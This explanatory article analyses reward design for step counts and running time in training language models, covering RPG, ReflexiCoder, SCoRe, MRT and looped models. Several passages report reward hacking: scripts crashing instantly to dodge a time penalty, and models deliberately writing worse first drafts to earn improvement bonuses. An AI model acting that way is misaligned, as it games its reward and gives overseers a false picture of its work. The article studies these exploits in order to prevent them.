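Tian and Yang's method, Reward-rate Policy Gradient (RPG), combines the two searches by updating ρ while training the policy. They used it to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, to write machine-learning programs. An action is a whole script, r is mainly a score for how well the script's predictions or its trained model perform, and δ is how long the script runs. After each training step, RPG re-estimates ρ from past scripts and rewards working scripts with r − ρδ.

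Finding the best achievable rate directly would mean comparing every possible policy. RPG instead estimates the rate of the greedy policy, which always chooses the action with the highest r − ρδ at the current price. Tian and Yang prove, for a simplified setting with finitely many choices, that exact estimates lead to the best rate in a finite number of rounds. With inexact estimates, their guarantee weakens as the ratio of the longest action to the shortest grows. In their main experiment, a script's time could count as anything from 0.1 to 600 seconds, a ratio of 6,000. At that ratio, even a 1% error leaves no useful lower limit on the rate, so the case for RPG on real programs rests on experiments.

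The first used 22 tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark built from data-science competitions. The baseline trained the same model on the score alone, with the same time limit. Both methods prompted the model to write efficient scripts and to improve the best scripts saved from earlier attempts. Tian and Yang compared the mean scores the two methods reached within the same total running time, with three runs per task. After they dropped the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements, RPG's scores were 19.2% higher on average. On a task about identifying who wrote horror stories, the baseline's script ran for 13 seconds and had a prediction error of 0.727. RPG's script used a simpler model, ran for 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469.

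Subtracting ρδ for the time a script takes created a loophole that Tian and Yang had to close. If a failed script scores 0, its reward is −ρδ, which is highest when the script crashes immediately. Crashing on the first line would then earn more reward than any working script whose score per unit of time was below ρ. They therefore gave every failed script a penalty of 10 and set its δ to the full time limit, however quickly it failed.

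The second experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. The policy proposed changes to an existing training script, and a larger model, GPT 5.6 Terra, wrote the code. RPG's reward was 10 minus the loss, plus a bonus of 5 for reaching the target and up to 3 more for going below it.

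Tian and Yang left these bonuses out when they estimated ρ, so that reaching the target would not increase the penalty for each second. A script that only just reaches 3.28 earns 6.72 without the bonus and 11.72 with it, so including the bonus would have raised the estimated rate from that script by about 74%. A sudden increase that large in the time penalty could have favoured short runs that miss the target. But with the bonuses left out of ρ, RPG no longer maximises the exact long-run rate of the reward it trains on. In effect, it penalises time at the rate at which scripts reduce the loss, and rewards reaching the target separately.

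By the end of the time budget, RPG's loss was 85.7% further below the target of 3.28 than the baseline's. For example, if the baseline had reached 3.270, RPG would have reached about 3.261. The experiment was small, with two runs of ten training steps each.

On MLE-Bench, the baseline did not penalise time within the limit, so the result is good evidence that penalising time helps when time is short. On NanoGPT, the baseline already lost one point of reward per second for scripts that reached the target, but its reward also differed from RPG's in how it scored the loss. Neither experiment compares RPG with an otherwise identical reward that uses a fixed, well-chosen penalty per second, a comparison that would test whether updating ρ is worth the effort.

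### When a rate is the right goal

A long-run rate is the right goal when tasks keep arriving, time is scarce and time saved on one task goes into another. Examples are a server with a queue of requests and an agent with a fixed number of hours for trying out scripts. The designer then doesn't have to guess a penalty per step, because the other available work determines it.

But a policy can also achieve a high rate by avoiding hard tasks. Suppose the policy in the earlier example could turn down a hard task before incurring the overhead and receive another task at once. It would turn down every hard task, because doing only easy ones would raise its rate from 0.083 to 0.133. Stephens describes the same prediction for predators, that the best forager completely ignores a poor type of prey, however common, if better prey is plentiful enough. This behaviour makes sense for a predator but is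 a failure in a service that has promised to answer every user.

A rate is also the wrong goal when the result has to reach a required level. A steady policy can have the same average rate as one that sometimes does very well and sometimes fails. Stephens reports experiments in which yellow-eyed juncos, small American songbirds, chose between a guaranteed reward and a variable one with the same average. Birds with enough food preferred the guaranteed reward, while birds with too little preferred the variable one. This fits an animal that is trying to avoid falling short of what it needs, rather than one that maximises its average.

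When there is only one task to solve, the time saved by stopping early can't be used on another. Suppose the correct penalty in the earlier hard task is 0.05 per step. Going from one step to four adds a penalty of 0.15 and gains 0.2, so the extra steps are worth taking. A policy that had learned a penalty of 0.083 per step from a stream of easier tasks would count 0.25 against those three steps and stop after the first step.

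## What happened when a code model was paid for improvement per reflection?

Jiang and colleagues added a bonus for improvement per revision to keep ReflexiCoder from settling on a fixed number of revisions. The trained model still revised its program exactly once on 1,303 of 1,304 problems from two benchmarks. The bonus is an obvious possible cause, but the published results don't rule out others.

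Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about eight billion weights, on roughly 16,800 programming problems. They call a refinement step a reflection cycle, and the review that begins it a reflection.

### The reward

With the published weights, a rollout with n cycles earns

R = F·P(n)·(0.5·T + E(n)) + F

F is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't, so a malformed response earns nothing.

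P(n) is the penalty on long runs. It equals 1 for up to five cycles. Beyond that, with k = n − 5,

P(n) = e^(−0.05k)·(1 − 0.1·sin(πk/2))/(1 + 0.1k²)

which is about 0.78 for six cycles and 0.65 for seven. The sine term makes the penalty slightly uneven, which Jiang and colleagues hoped would jolt the policy out of repeating the same error. But the model's instructions allow at most five programs per problem, a draft and four revisions, so a rollout that follows the instructions never incurs the penalty.

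T is the trajectory reward:

T = (1 if rₙ = 1, otherwise 0) + 0.5·(w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ)

Each m scores the change made by one cycle. A gain of Δ in the test score gives an m of tanh(10Δ), which is 0.76 for a gain of 0.1 and almost 1 for a gain of 0.3. A loss of the same size gives the negative of that value. A cycle that leaves an imperfect program no better gets −1, and one that leaves a perfect program alone gets 0.05. The weights w add up to 1 and grow by about 22% each cycle, so later cycles count more.

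E(n) is the efficiency bonus. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

E(n) = (1/n if rₙ = 1, otherwise 0) + (rₙ − r₀)/max(1, n − 1)

Jiang and colleagues describe this as a reward for average gain per reflection, but the second part divides by n − 1 rather than n. One and two cycles therefore have the same divisor, and only the 1/n part distinguishes them.

The paper gives no worked examples. The table below applies its formulas and weights to some hypothetical rollouts:

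| Test scores, starting with the draft | Cycles | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 1 | 2.51 |
| 0.4 → 1 | 1 | 3.35 |
| 0.4 → 0.7 → 1 | 2 | 2.85 |
| 0.4 → 0.6 → 0.8 → 1 | 3 | 2.37 |
| 0 → 1 | 1 | 3.75 |
| 0.4 → 0.7 | 1 | 1.55 |
| 0 → 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the second row, for example, the reward includes 1 for the format, 0.75 for half the trajectory reward, and an efficiency bonus of 1 for the correct program plus 0.6 for the improvement.

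If a model can repair a program in one cycle, it loses reward by taking two or three. The proof about averages predicts this preference for short runs, although here the 1/n part contributes much of it. The model still has no incentive to abandon a program that has bugs. If its first cycle takes the program from 0.4 to 0.7, its reward is 1.55. A second cycle raises that to 2.85 if it fixes the rest and lowers it to 1.27 if it changes nothing, so it is worth taking whenever its chance of success is above 17%. If the first revision still fails every test, another failed attempt leaves the reward at 0.75 and a successful one raises it to 3.02, so any chance of success justifies another cycle, up to the limit of four.

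Under this reward, a policy with access to its test scores would therefore vary its number of cycles with difficulty. ReflexiCoder doesn't have those scores when it decides whether to stop, and a second cycle on a program that is already correct lowers the reward from 3.35 to 2.72. Suppose the draft scored 0.4 and the revised program scores either 1 or 0.7, but the model can't tell which. If a second cycle would always repair an incorrect program and never break a correct one, the model should stop when it estimates more than a 67% chance that the program is correct. The threshold falls to 45% if a second cycle would repair only half of the incorrect programs, and to 6% if it would repair one in five. A model that is poor at finding its own bugs therefore gets the most reward by stopping after one cycle, almost regardless of the problem.

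### One reflection on almost every problem

Jiang and colleagues counted how often the model reflected on each task in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, and BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks that rely on many software libraries. The model reflected once on every task except one in BigCodeBench, where it did not reflect at all.

They call this pattern "disciplined". They think the model has learned to write a correct program on the first attempt and then needs only one short pass to tidy it. That is plausible for HumanEval, where 95.73% of the final programs passed. But on BigCodeBench only 36.84% passed, so the model stopped after one reflection on about 720 tasks it had not solved.

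One reflection is also the fewest the instructions permit. The model drafts a program and then must review it. If the review finds a bug, the model writes a fix and must review that too. If the review finds no bug, the model writes one optimised version and stops. A draft that needs a repair therefore takes at least two reflections, and a single reflection means the model judged its draft correct.

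The model may have failed the unsolved BigCodeBench tasks by approving wrong drafts, by breaking correct ones while optimising them, or by fixing what it thought was the only bug and then stopping without the second review. As the paper describes it, the format check covers only the order and pairing of the parts and the number of reflections, so a model that skipped the second review could probably still earn the full reward. Each reflection opens with a status line, either "bug detected" or "optimization only". Counting those lines would separate most of these cases, but Jiang and colleagues do not report a count.

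The paper includes one rollout with two reflection cycles, on a problem about counting stretches of a list in which suitably scaled values strictly increase. The first reflection corrects a comparison that wrongly accepted equal neighbours. The second finds no bug and makes the program faster. So the trained model can go on to a second reflection after it finds a bug. One chosen example can't show how often it does so, but it makes a failure to detect bugs a more likely explanation for the benchmark counts than an inability to continue.

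It is unclear whether one reflection was too few, because Jiang and colleagues report neither the test scores of the drafts nor the effect of forcing extra cycles. Extra cycles might have helped very little. Fan and colleagues found that forcing BAGEL to make more edits did not raise its accuracy until reinforcement learning had made it better at editing. If ReflexiCoder could not find its remaining bugs without tests, stopping on those 720 tasks saved computation without lowering its accuracy.

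The closest available comparison is with the same model when it does not reflect. Without the special instructions, ReflexiCoder answers in a single pass and scores 94.51% on HumanEval and 35.00% on BigCodeBench. With them, it solves about two more tasks on HumanEval and 21 more on BigCodeBench. Even this small gain may not come from the reflection, because the instructions also change how the model reasons before it writes the draft.

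That earlier reasoning accounts for most of the model's output. With reflection, a HumanEval response averages 2,215 tokens, of which 1,743 come before the draft. The draft, the review and the revised program share the other 471. Total length ranges from 551 to 11,107 tokens on HumanEval and from 695 to 16,385 on BigCodeBench. The model may therefore still write more on harder problems, although Jiang and colleagues do not relate length to difficulty. Their reward counts cycles, not tokens, so it does not discourage long reasoning before the first program. Even so, the responses are 47% shorter than those of the original Qwen3-8B on HumanEval and 54% shorter on BigCodeBench.

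### What removing the bonus changed

The strongest evidence for E(n) comes from an ablation, which retrains the model without one part of the reward. Two of its four benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CodeForces, consist of difficult contest-style programming problems.

| Reward used in training | HumanEval | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 94.51 | 35.00 | 52.21 | 37.34 |
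| Without E(n) | 91.46 | 33.42 | 42.41 | 29.92 |
| Without the improvement scores m | 93.29 | 34.74 | 39.19 | 34.10 |
| Without P(n) | 92.68 | 33.68 | 52.09 | 35.84 |

Removing E(n) lowered the LiveCodeBench score by almost ten points and the CodeForces score by more than seven. Drops that large are unlikely to be due to chance. The last row gives a rough idea of the noise: removing P(n), which should hardly matter when rollouts stay within the limit, changed the scores by between 0.1 and 1.8 points.

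But the scores for the full reward come from single-pass mode, in which the model does not reflect. The ablation shows that training with E(n) made the model better at writing a program in one go, but it doesn't measure how well the model used its reflections. Jiang and colleagues also don't report how many times the model reflected when they trained it without E(n), so we can't tell whether the bonus produced the fixed count, failed to prevent it or had no effect on it.

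E(n) also rewards both correctness and improvement. A correct program after one cycle earns 0.5 through the trajectory reward and another 1 through the 1/n part of E(n). Removing E(n) therefore removes two thirds of this direct reward for correctness, along with the reward for improvement. The lower scores may come mainly from the lost correctness reward. Training one model without the 1/n part and another without the improvement part would separate the two effects.

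For the same reason, the ablation can't rule out that a plain correctness reward would have done nearly as well. Jiang and colleagues did compare ReflexiCoder with a version trained only on whether its program passed, and ReflexiCoder was 5.22 points better on average over three benchmarks. That supports the reward as a whole, with its format, trajectory and efficiency terms together.

### More reward for a worse draft

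Under Jiang and colleagues' formula, a program that fails every test and then passes them all earns 3.75, while one that is correct from the start earns 2.51. This contradicts their statement that the highest rewards go to rollouts in which the first program is already correct and needs only a brief optimisation. The improvement part of E(n) accounts for 1 of the 1.24 difference. The rest comes from the trajectory reward, which is almost 1 for a large gain and 0.05 for an unchanged perfect program.

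A policy could exploit this by deliberately writing a useless draft and saving the real program for the revision. If the revision also fails, the rollout gets a reward of 0.75. If the revision has more than a 59% chance of passing, this strategy gets a higher average reward than writing a draft that is certain to be right.

This can happen without any planning by the policy. Suppose a GRPO group contains one program that was right from the start, one repaired from 0.4, one repaired from 0, and one that failed throughout. Their rewards are 2.51, 3.35, 3.75 and 0.75, with a mean of 2.59. The program right from the start has a slightly negative advantage, about −0.07, and the one repaired from 0 has the highest, about +1.01. Training applies that advantage to the whole rollout, so the bad draft becomes more likely along with the repair.

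Subtracting the starting score looks harmless because, in many reinforcement learning problems, it is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer may add

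γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount, and the best policy stays the same.

The reason is that the added terms cancel. With γ = 1, moving through states A, B and C adds Φ(B) − Φ(A) and then Φ(C) − Φ(B), which sum to Φ(C) − Φ(A), so only the first and last states matter. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the starting state does not depend on the policy, and in a long enough discounted task the end term shrinks to nothing. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by the same constant. For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires that the leftover end term not depend on the agent's actions. Designers usually meet this requirement by setting the potential to zero at every final state.

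The improvement rₙ − r₀ looks like shaping with the test score as the potential. But the rollout starts from the problem statement, before any program exists, and the policy itself writes the draft that determines r₀. Proper shaping would give the problem statement a fixed potential, say zero, so that writing the draft earned r₀. Adding that to the later improvement gives

r₀ + (rₙ − r₀) = rₙ

and the quality of the draft drops out. ReflexiCoder's reward leaves out the payment for the draft and keeps the subtraction.

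The end term rₙ also depends on the policy, so this version is still not strictly neutral. The term is harmless because it only adds weight to the quality of the final program, which the designer wants anyway. Dividing by the number of cycles also departs from shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that, apart from rescaling the reward, only adding differences in potential is safe in every environment.

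Rewards of other forms have led to well-known mistakes. In slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. It earned reward for moving towards its goal and received no penalty for moving away, so it gained more with each lap. ReflexiCoder's reward penalises a revision that lowers the test score, which rules out the direct equivalent of riding in circles. But it does not penalise a bad draft if a later revision repairs it.

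For rollouts with one cycle, two changes together would remove the incentive to repair a faulty program rather than write a correct one at the start. Replacing rₙ − r₀ with rₙ in the efficiency bonus raises the reward for a program that is correct from the start to 3.51, compared with 3.75 for a repaired one. Scoring an unchanged perfect program at 1 instead of 0.05 closes the remaining gap.

### Do models learn to write bad drafts?

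Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded progress between attempts before ReflexiCoder did. In their method, SCoRe, a model answers a question, reads an instruction to look for errors, and answers again. They were trying to solve the opposite problem, which was that a model rewarded only for its second answer learned to write the best first answer it could and then leave it almost unchanged.

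SCoRe trains a model in two stages. In the first stage, only the second answer earns reward, and a strong penalty keeps the model's first answers close to the original model's. In the second stage, both answers earn reward, and the second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 10 and all the rewards are added together, two correct answers earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 11.

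Under that total, the incentive to start with a wrong answer is far stronger than in ReflexiCoder, but the models largely did not act on it. On a set of mathematics problems, the original model scored 52.6% on its first answer and 41.4% on its second. After SCoRe, it scored 60.0% and 64.4%. Without the bonus, SCoRe training produced scores of 60.0% and 62.6%. On HumanEval, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems, while second-answer accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

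The way training assigns credit may explain this. According to Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, SCoRe computes the reward for each answer independently. The tokens of the first answer therefore get no credit for a later improvement, so training does not encourage the model to make that answer worse. ReflexiCoder's version of GRPO does not separate rewards in this way.

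Cho and colleagues also tested the incentive directly. They trained small models, with between 1 and 1.5 billion weights, to write a program and then correct it. The reward was

(r₂ − r₁) + γr₁

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that the two programs pass, and γ here sets how much the first program counts. With γ = 0 the reward is pure improvement, and the model often increased it by deliberately lowering r₁. With γ = 1 only the second program matters. The two programs then became almost the same and the model did not learn to correct itself. A setting of 2, which rewards both programs, made training unstable.

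They settled on a weight of 0.5, which weakens the incentive to fail the first draft but does not remove it. The reward is then r₂ − 0.5r₁, so a failed draft followed by a correct program earns 1, while two correct programs earn 0.5. In practice the drafts did not collapse. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 45.0% with its first program and 54.2% with its second. Before any of this training, with three worked examples in its prompt, it had scored 43.8% and 44.6%, so almost all of the gain was in the second program.

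Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report the same exploit in a different kind of task. Their model answers a question, argues against its own answer, and decides whether to change it. A correct final answer earns double if both the first answer and the objection were wrong, which could encourage the model to begin with a wrong answer. They write that this "is real and has been observed in this codebase", and they check for it in their results. Their published reward removes most of the incentive by rewarding the first answer too. The model earns 2 if its first and final answers are both correct, and also 2 if its final answer is correct after a wrong first answer and a wrong objection, before smaller rewards for judging the objection correctly.

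With that reward, Qwen3-8B's first answers improved from 53.3% to 55.6% on average over nine benchmarks. Abbasloo and Cheng trained the same model with SCoRe, using a bonus weight of 10, and its first answers reached 55.3%. On Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe raised the first answers from 27.0% to 32.9%, while four other training rewards all reached about 37%. The bonus might have limited SCoRe's gain there, but so might its first stage, which took half of the training and kept the first answers close to the original model's.

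There is no direct evidence that ReflexiCoder learned to write bad drafts. Its single-pass accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 37.75% to 52.21%, so it did not lose the ability to write a good program at the first attempt. But that score comes from the mode without reflection instructions, and a habit of writing weak drafts could appear only in the mode that rewarded them. With reflection instructions, the model uses about 35% fewer reasoning tokens before its HumanEval drafts than it does in a single pass. This could be because it reasons more efficiently or because it puts less effort into a draft it can revise. Computing the reward required a test score for every draft during training, so comparing the average r₀ early and late in training would help to tell these explanations apart.

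## Why do policies settle on one number of steps whatever the task?

Policies can settle on a single step count even when their reward has no term like ReflexiCoder's average gain. The causes lie in what the policy can observe, what its training rollouts contain, and the limits it trained under.

### The policy can't see how good its answer is

A policy that can't judge its own drafts can do no better than to use the same number of steps for every task. In the three-task example, the best single number was three steps, which gave a mean net value of 0.764, compared with 0.796 for a policy that can judge its drafts.

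Even partial information about difficulty helps a lot. If the policy can recognise the easiest task but can't tell the other two apart, its best choice is to take no steps on the easiest task and three on each of the others. This gives a mean net value of 0.787, which recovers nearly three quarters of the difference.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) directly measured the value of a visible signal in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*. They trained small looped models, which pass their input through the same layers several times, on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. Each pass, or loop, is a step, and the models could use at most six. With the same number of loops for every expression, the best models needed 3.5 loops to reach 99% accuracy. When the same models stopped as soon as they gave one answer a high enough probability, they needed about 1.5 loops on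 average.

Changing the step penalty doesn't solve this problem. A higher penalty may move the policy from three steps to two, but it can't make the count depend on something the policy doesn't observe.

### Every rollout in the group takes the same number of steps

Suppose the reward is Q − c·n, where Q scores the answer, c is the penalty per step and n is the number of steps. If every rollout in a GRPO group takes the same number of steps, they all receive the same penalty, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The advantages then depend only on which answers were correct. Tripling c would not change them, and they would not push the policy toward more steps even if n were far too low.

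The policy can learn a different step count only if it sometimes samples one. If it takes an extra step in 1% of rollouts, about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain a longer one. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% will.

Training tends to reduce this variation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a "rich-get-richer" loop, in which outcomes that a policy already samples more often contribute more to each update and so become even more common. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports that rewards within a group lost their variability as the policy concentrated on fewer completions. The change can be fast. In *Thinkless* (2025), where a model chose between long and short reasoning, the number of long responses fell below 10 within 120 updates under standard GRPO.

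Designers have tried several ways to stop a policy from settling on one option. *CHASE* (2026) adds a term to its training objective to stop a looped model from collapsing to a single depth. Some of the methods that Zhu and Li survey increase the reward for reasoning formats that the policy rarely samples. *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts* (2025) fixes the opening of each response so that half of every group uses one style of reasoning and half uses another, then compares the rewards of the two halves. A designer could do the same with step counts, for example by making half the rollouts stop after one revision and the other half continue to three.

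### Training at a single budget

Most reasoning models train under a single maximum length. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, argue that this misallocates effort. The model has no reason to be brief on easy problems. On hard ones, it may run out of tokens without getting any closer to a solution, and the reward doesn't distinguish failed attempts that were on the right track from those that weren't.

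Researchers examined a model with 32 billion weights that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They split its reasoning into episodes at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", cut it off after different numbers of episodes, and made the model answer immediately. In responses with 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy rose with each episode. In responses with 41 to 45, further episodes often added nothing and sometimes lowered accuracy. A majority vote over several answers, each based on fewer episodes, worked better than continuing.

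Their method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), adds a reward for progress. Let J be the probability of a correct answer if the model stops and answers immediately. An episode earns

progress = J after the episode − J before it

multiplied by a weight α. An episode that raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 earns 0.2α, and one that leaves it at 0.5 earns nothing. Unlike an average gain per step, the total doesn't shrink when the same improvement takes more episodes, because the intermediate terms cancel as they do in reward shaping.

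The reinforcement learning version of MRT also deals with the loss of variation. It generates a response for a random number of episodes, then samples several completions from that point. Half of them stop and answer, and half continue reasoning. Training can therefore compare stopping with continuing from the same point, which the policy needs in order to learn when to stop.

Qu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model with 1.5 billion weights, in three ways and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. It scored 54.5% before this training, 55.0% after GRPO with a reward for correct answers, 55.9% after MRT, and 50.8% after training with an explicit length penalty. A second model started at 44.9% and scored 46.0% after GRPO and 47.1% after MRT. MRT was also 1.2 to 1.6 times as token-efficient as training on correctness alone.

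The gains over GRPO are only about one percentage point, though they appeared on both models. The models trained with up to 16,384 tokens, and MRT still had the smallest average shortfall from perfect accuracy when Qu and colleagues forced them to continue to twice that length. MRT also trained at a single budget, so these results are evidence for rewarding progress, not for varying the budget. Qu and colleagues did not find a model that used one fixed length, so the results concern wasted effort in general.

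### Hidden time limits

A time limit can distort a policy even without a penalty for steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) shows this in a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move subtracts 1, staying still is free, and every episode ends after three steps. An agent that can see the remaining time learns to walk to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and to stay still otherwise. An agent that can't see it always walks towards the nearest goal, even when it can't arrive in time.

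The error comes from bootstrapping, in which the agent estimates the value of a position from its current estimate for the next one. Next to the large goal, a move earns 50 − 1 = 49. From positions further away, the limit ends the episode right after the move about a third of the time. The learned value is therefore

v = ⅔·(−1 + 0.99·v′) + ⅓·(−1)

where v′ is the value of the best neighbouring position and 0.99 is the discount. Two moves from the large goal, this gives about 31. That is wrong whatever the time left: with two steps remaining the position is worth 47.5, and with one it is worth 0, because the agent should stay still. Four moves away, the formula still gives about 12, although no agent can cover that distance in three steps.

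Another of their examples shows how a hidden time limit forces uniform behaviour. An agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 but then loses 1 at every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment. If the agent can't see the time, and the limit is longer than one step, its best policy is never to jump.

Pardo and colleagues propose two remedies. If the agent will face the time limit in use, its input should include the remaining time. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the agent should continue to bootstrap at the cut-off, adding the estimated value of the position where the episode stopped instead of treating it as worthless. In the grid, an agent trained this way goes for the goal worth 50 from every position. A simulated one-legged robot trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

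GRPO scores complete rollouts and doesn't bootstrap, so the value of unreachable goals can't spread to earlier states in the same way. But a policy trained with GRPO still can't time its last move without knowing the step limit. If the limit never changes during training, the policy can work out the remaining time by counting its steps. A model that writes out its work can usually do this, but it then learns a schedule that fits only that limit.

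*AdaTurn* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how changing the turn limit affects models that answer questions about detailed images by zooming in on one region after another, with one tool call per turn. An existing model, Mini-o3, scored 48.0% on a hard benchmark when allowed 32 turns and 26.5% when allowed four. With four turns, it often kept requesting tools until it ran out of turns, without giving an answer.

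One earlier training method scored attempts that ran out of turns as wrong, which discouraged long searches and tied the policy to the training limit. Mini-o3's training ignored these attempts, so the model never learned what to do when it reached the limit. AdaTurn puts the turn limit in the prompt, varies it during training, and asks for a final answer when the turns run out, then rewards that answer like any other. It scored 39.0% with a limit of four turns and 48.1% with a limit of 32. These results don't show how much each of the three changes contributed, but they do show that one policy can do well under both limits.

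### From Adaptive Computation Time to latent reasoning

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network learn how many times to update its internal state before producing an output. After each update, a halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops when these numbers add up to at least 0.99.

Training minimises the prediction error plus τ times a ponder cost, N + R. N is the number of updates, and R is 1 minus the running total of the halting unit's outputs before the last update. If the halting unit produces 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the network stops after three updates and R is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the ponder cost is 3.3. The cost includes R because N changes only in whole numbers and so provides no useful gradient for training, while R changes smoothly.

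An excessive step penalty can by itself make a network use a fixed number of steps. One of Graves's tasks was to decide whether a list contained an odd or even number of ones, with up to 64 bits to check. Without extra updates, the network was wrong almost 40% of the time. With intermediate values of the step penalty, τ, it became accurate, and the number of updates grew roughly in line with the number of bits. When τ was too high, the network made about the same number of updates for every list, and errors rose sharply on the longer ones. Graves found the results quite sensitive to τ and had no general way to choose it, except where computation and errors both have a known financial cost.

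Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked whether the adaptation mattered. They removed the halting unit and repeated the update a fixed number of times for every input. For each task, the table gives the adaptive setting that learned fastest, along with some of the fixed counts that worked:

| Task | Method | Training steps to solve it | Average updates per input |
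|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Adaptive | 53,000 | 1.81 |
| Parity | Fixed at 2 | 22,000 | 2.00 |
| Addition | Adaptive | 899,000 | 5.08 |
| Addition | Fixed at 3 | 997,000 | 3.00 |
| Addition | Fixed at 5 | 514,000 | 5.00 |

Much of the benefit of Adaptive Computation Time on these tasks may therefore have come from repeating the update rather than from choosing when to stop. The evidence is limited to two artificial tasks, and the designer still has to find the right number of updates for each, since two were enough for parity but not for addition.

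Halting units in looped language models can also produce a nearly fixed count because of the rule that converts their stopping probabilities into a decision to stop. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) gives an example in which the halting unit spreads its stopping probability over eight loops. The average is 3.7 loops, but 18% of the probability falls on the eighth. A rule that stops once the total reaches 90% has to run all eight, because the first seven add up to only 82%. The paper's models that were trained like Graves's, on a weighted mixture of the states from different loops, predicted an average of fewer than four loops but ran an average of 7.6 to 7.9.

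Stopping these models sooner made their predictions much worse, because training had never scored the state of any single loop. Scoring every loop separately fixed this, but only with strong added pressure to stop early. The number of loops then fell to about three.

Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, used reinforcement learning to train a model out of always taking the same number of steps. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, reasons without words by feeding its internal state back in as the next input, and a small classifier decides after each step whether to stop. Imitation training had taught the model to take six steps on every mathematics problem. During reinforcement learning, the reward favoured shorter correct attempts if every attempt in the group was correct, and longer correct attempts otherwise.

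After this training, the model took between zero and six steps, averaging 1.76. Its accuracy went from 49.7% to 50.1%. Longer attempts were wrong more often, which suggests that the model took more steps on harder problems. A second model, trained on varied lengths from the start, went from an average of 8.3 steps to 1.9, but its accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.1%.

A policy that settles on a fixed number of steps can sometimes move away from it. Ning and colleagues tested the model by always taking its most likely choice, which can hide variation that still appears when training samples at random. But neither model ever took more steps than its longest attempt before reinforcement learning, even though the reward favoured longer correct attempts on harder problems. Longer attempts may have been too rare in the training groups for the reward to reinforce them.

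### When a fixed count is the better choice

A fixed count makes the delay and the amount of computation predictable, as *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) notes in introducing Ouro, a looped model that can stop after any of its four loops. It also suits servers that generate responses in batches, because in a simple implementation every response in a batch waits for the one that needs the most loops.

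Wu and colleagues measured this with their improved halting unit in a model with 370 million weights. Tokens needed 2.8 loops on average, but a batch of 32 ran for 4.4. The model was about 1.6 times as fast as when it ran all eight loops, while a fixed count of 2.8 would have made it about 2.3 times as fast. It predicted text better than a model without a halting unit that ran for 2.8 loops, but nearly all of this advantage disappeared when that model ran for 4.4.

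Adapting the number of steps to the task helps little if extra steps improve every task by a similar amount, or hardly at all. In Wu and colleagues' smallest models, training with three loops instead of eight raised the prediction error by only about 0.02 bits per byte of text. When they kept the adaptive model's loop counts but assigned them to tokens at random, the error rose by only 0.008.

Adaptive stopping can also fail on unfamiliar tasks. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala (2026) trained a small classifier to stop Ouro early, with thresholds meant to limit the loss of accuracy to one percentage point. On one of two benchmarks not used to develop the classifier, it stopped Ouro too soon on most questions, and accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points.

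*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) compared fixed loop counts with adaptive stopping in Ouro and another looped model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adaptive stopping was more accurate at every average number of loops. The paper's scheduler, which batches responses of different depths, requires each stop to be predicted one loop in advance, and this did not reduce accuracy. The disagreement with the earlier results may come from the different tasks, since extra loops barely improved text prediction in Wu and colleagues' models and may matter more for solving problems.

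### How to test a fixed-count policy

The first test is to plot the number of steps against difficulty. The measure of difficulty should not depend on how many steps the policy took. Popescu and colleagues used the number of operations in each expression, and for programs a designer could use the pass rate of first drafts. It also helps to plot sampled attempts as well as the policy's most likely ones, because if the step count varies between samples, training can reinforce the counts that earn more reward.

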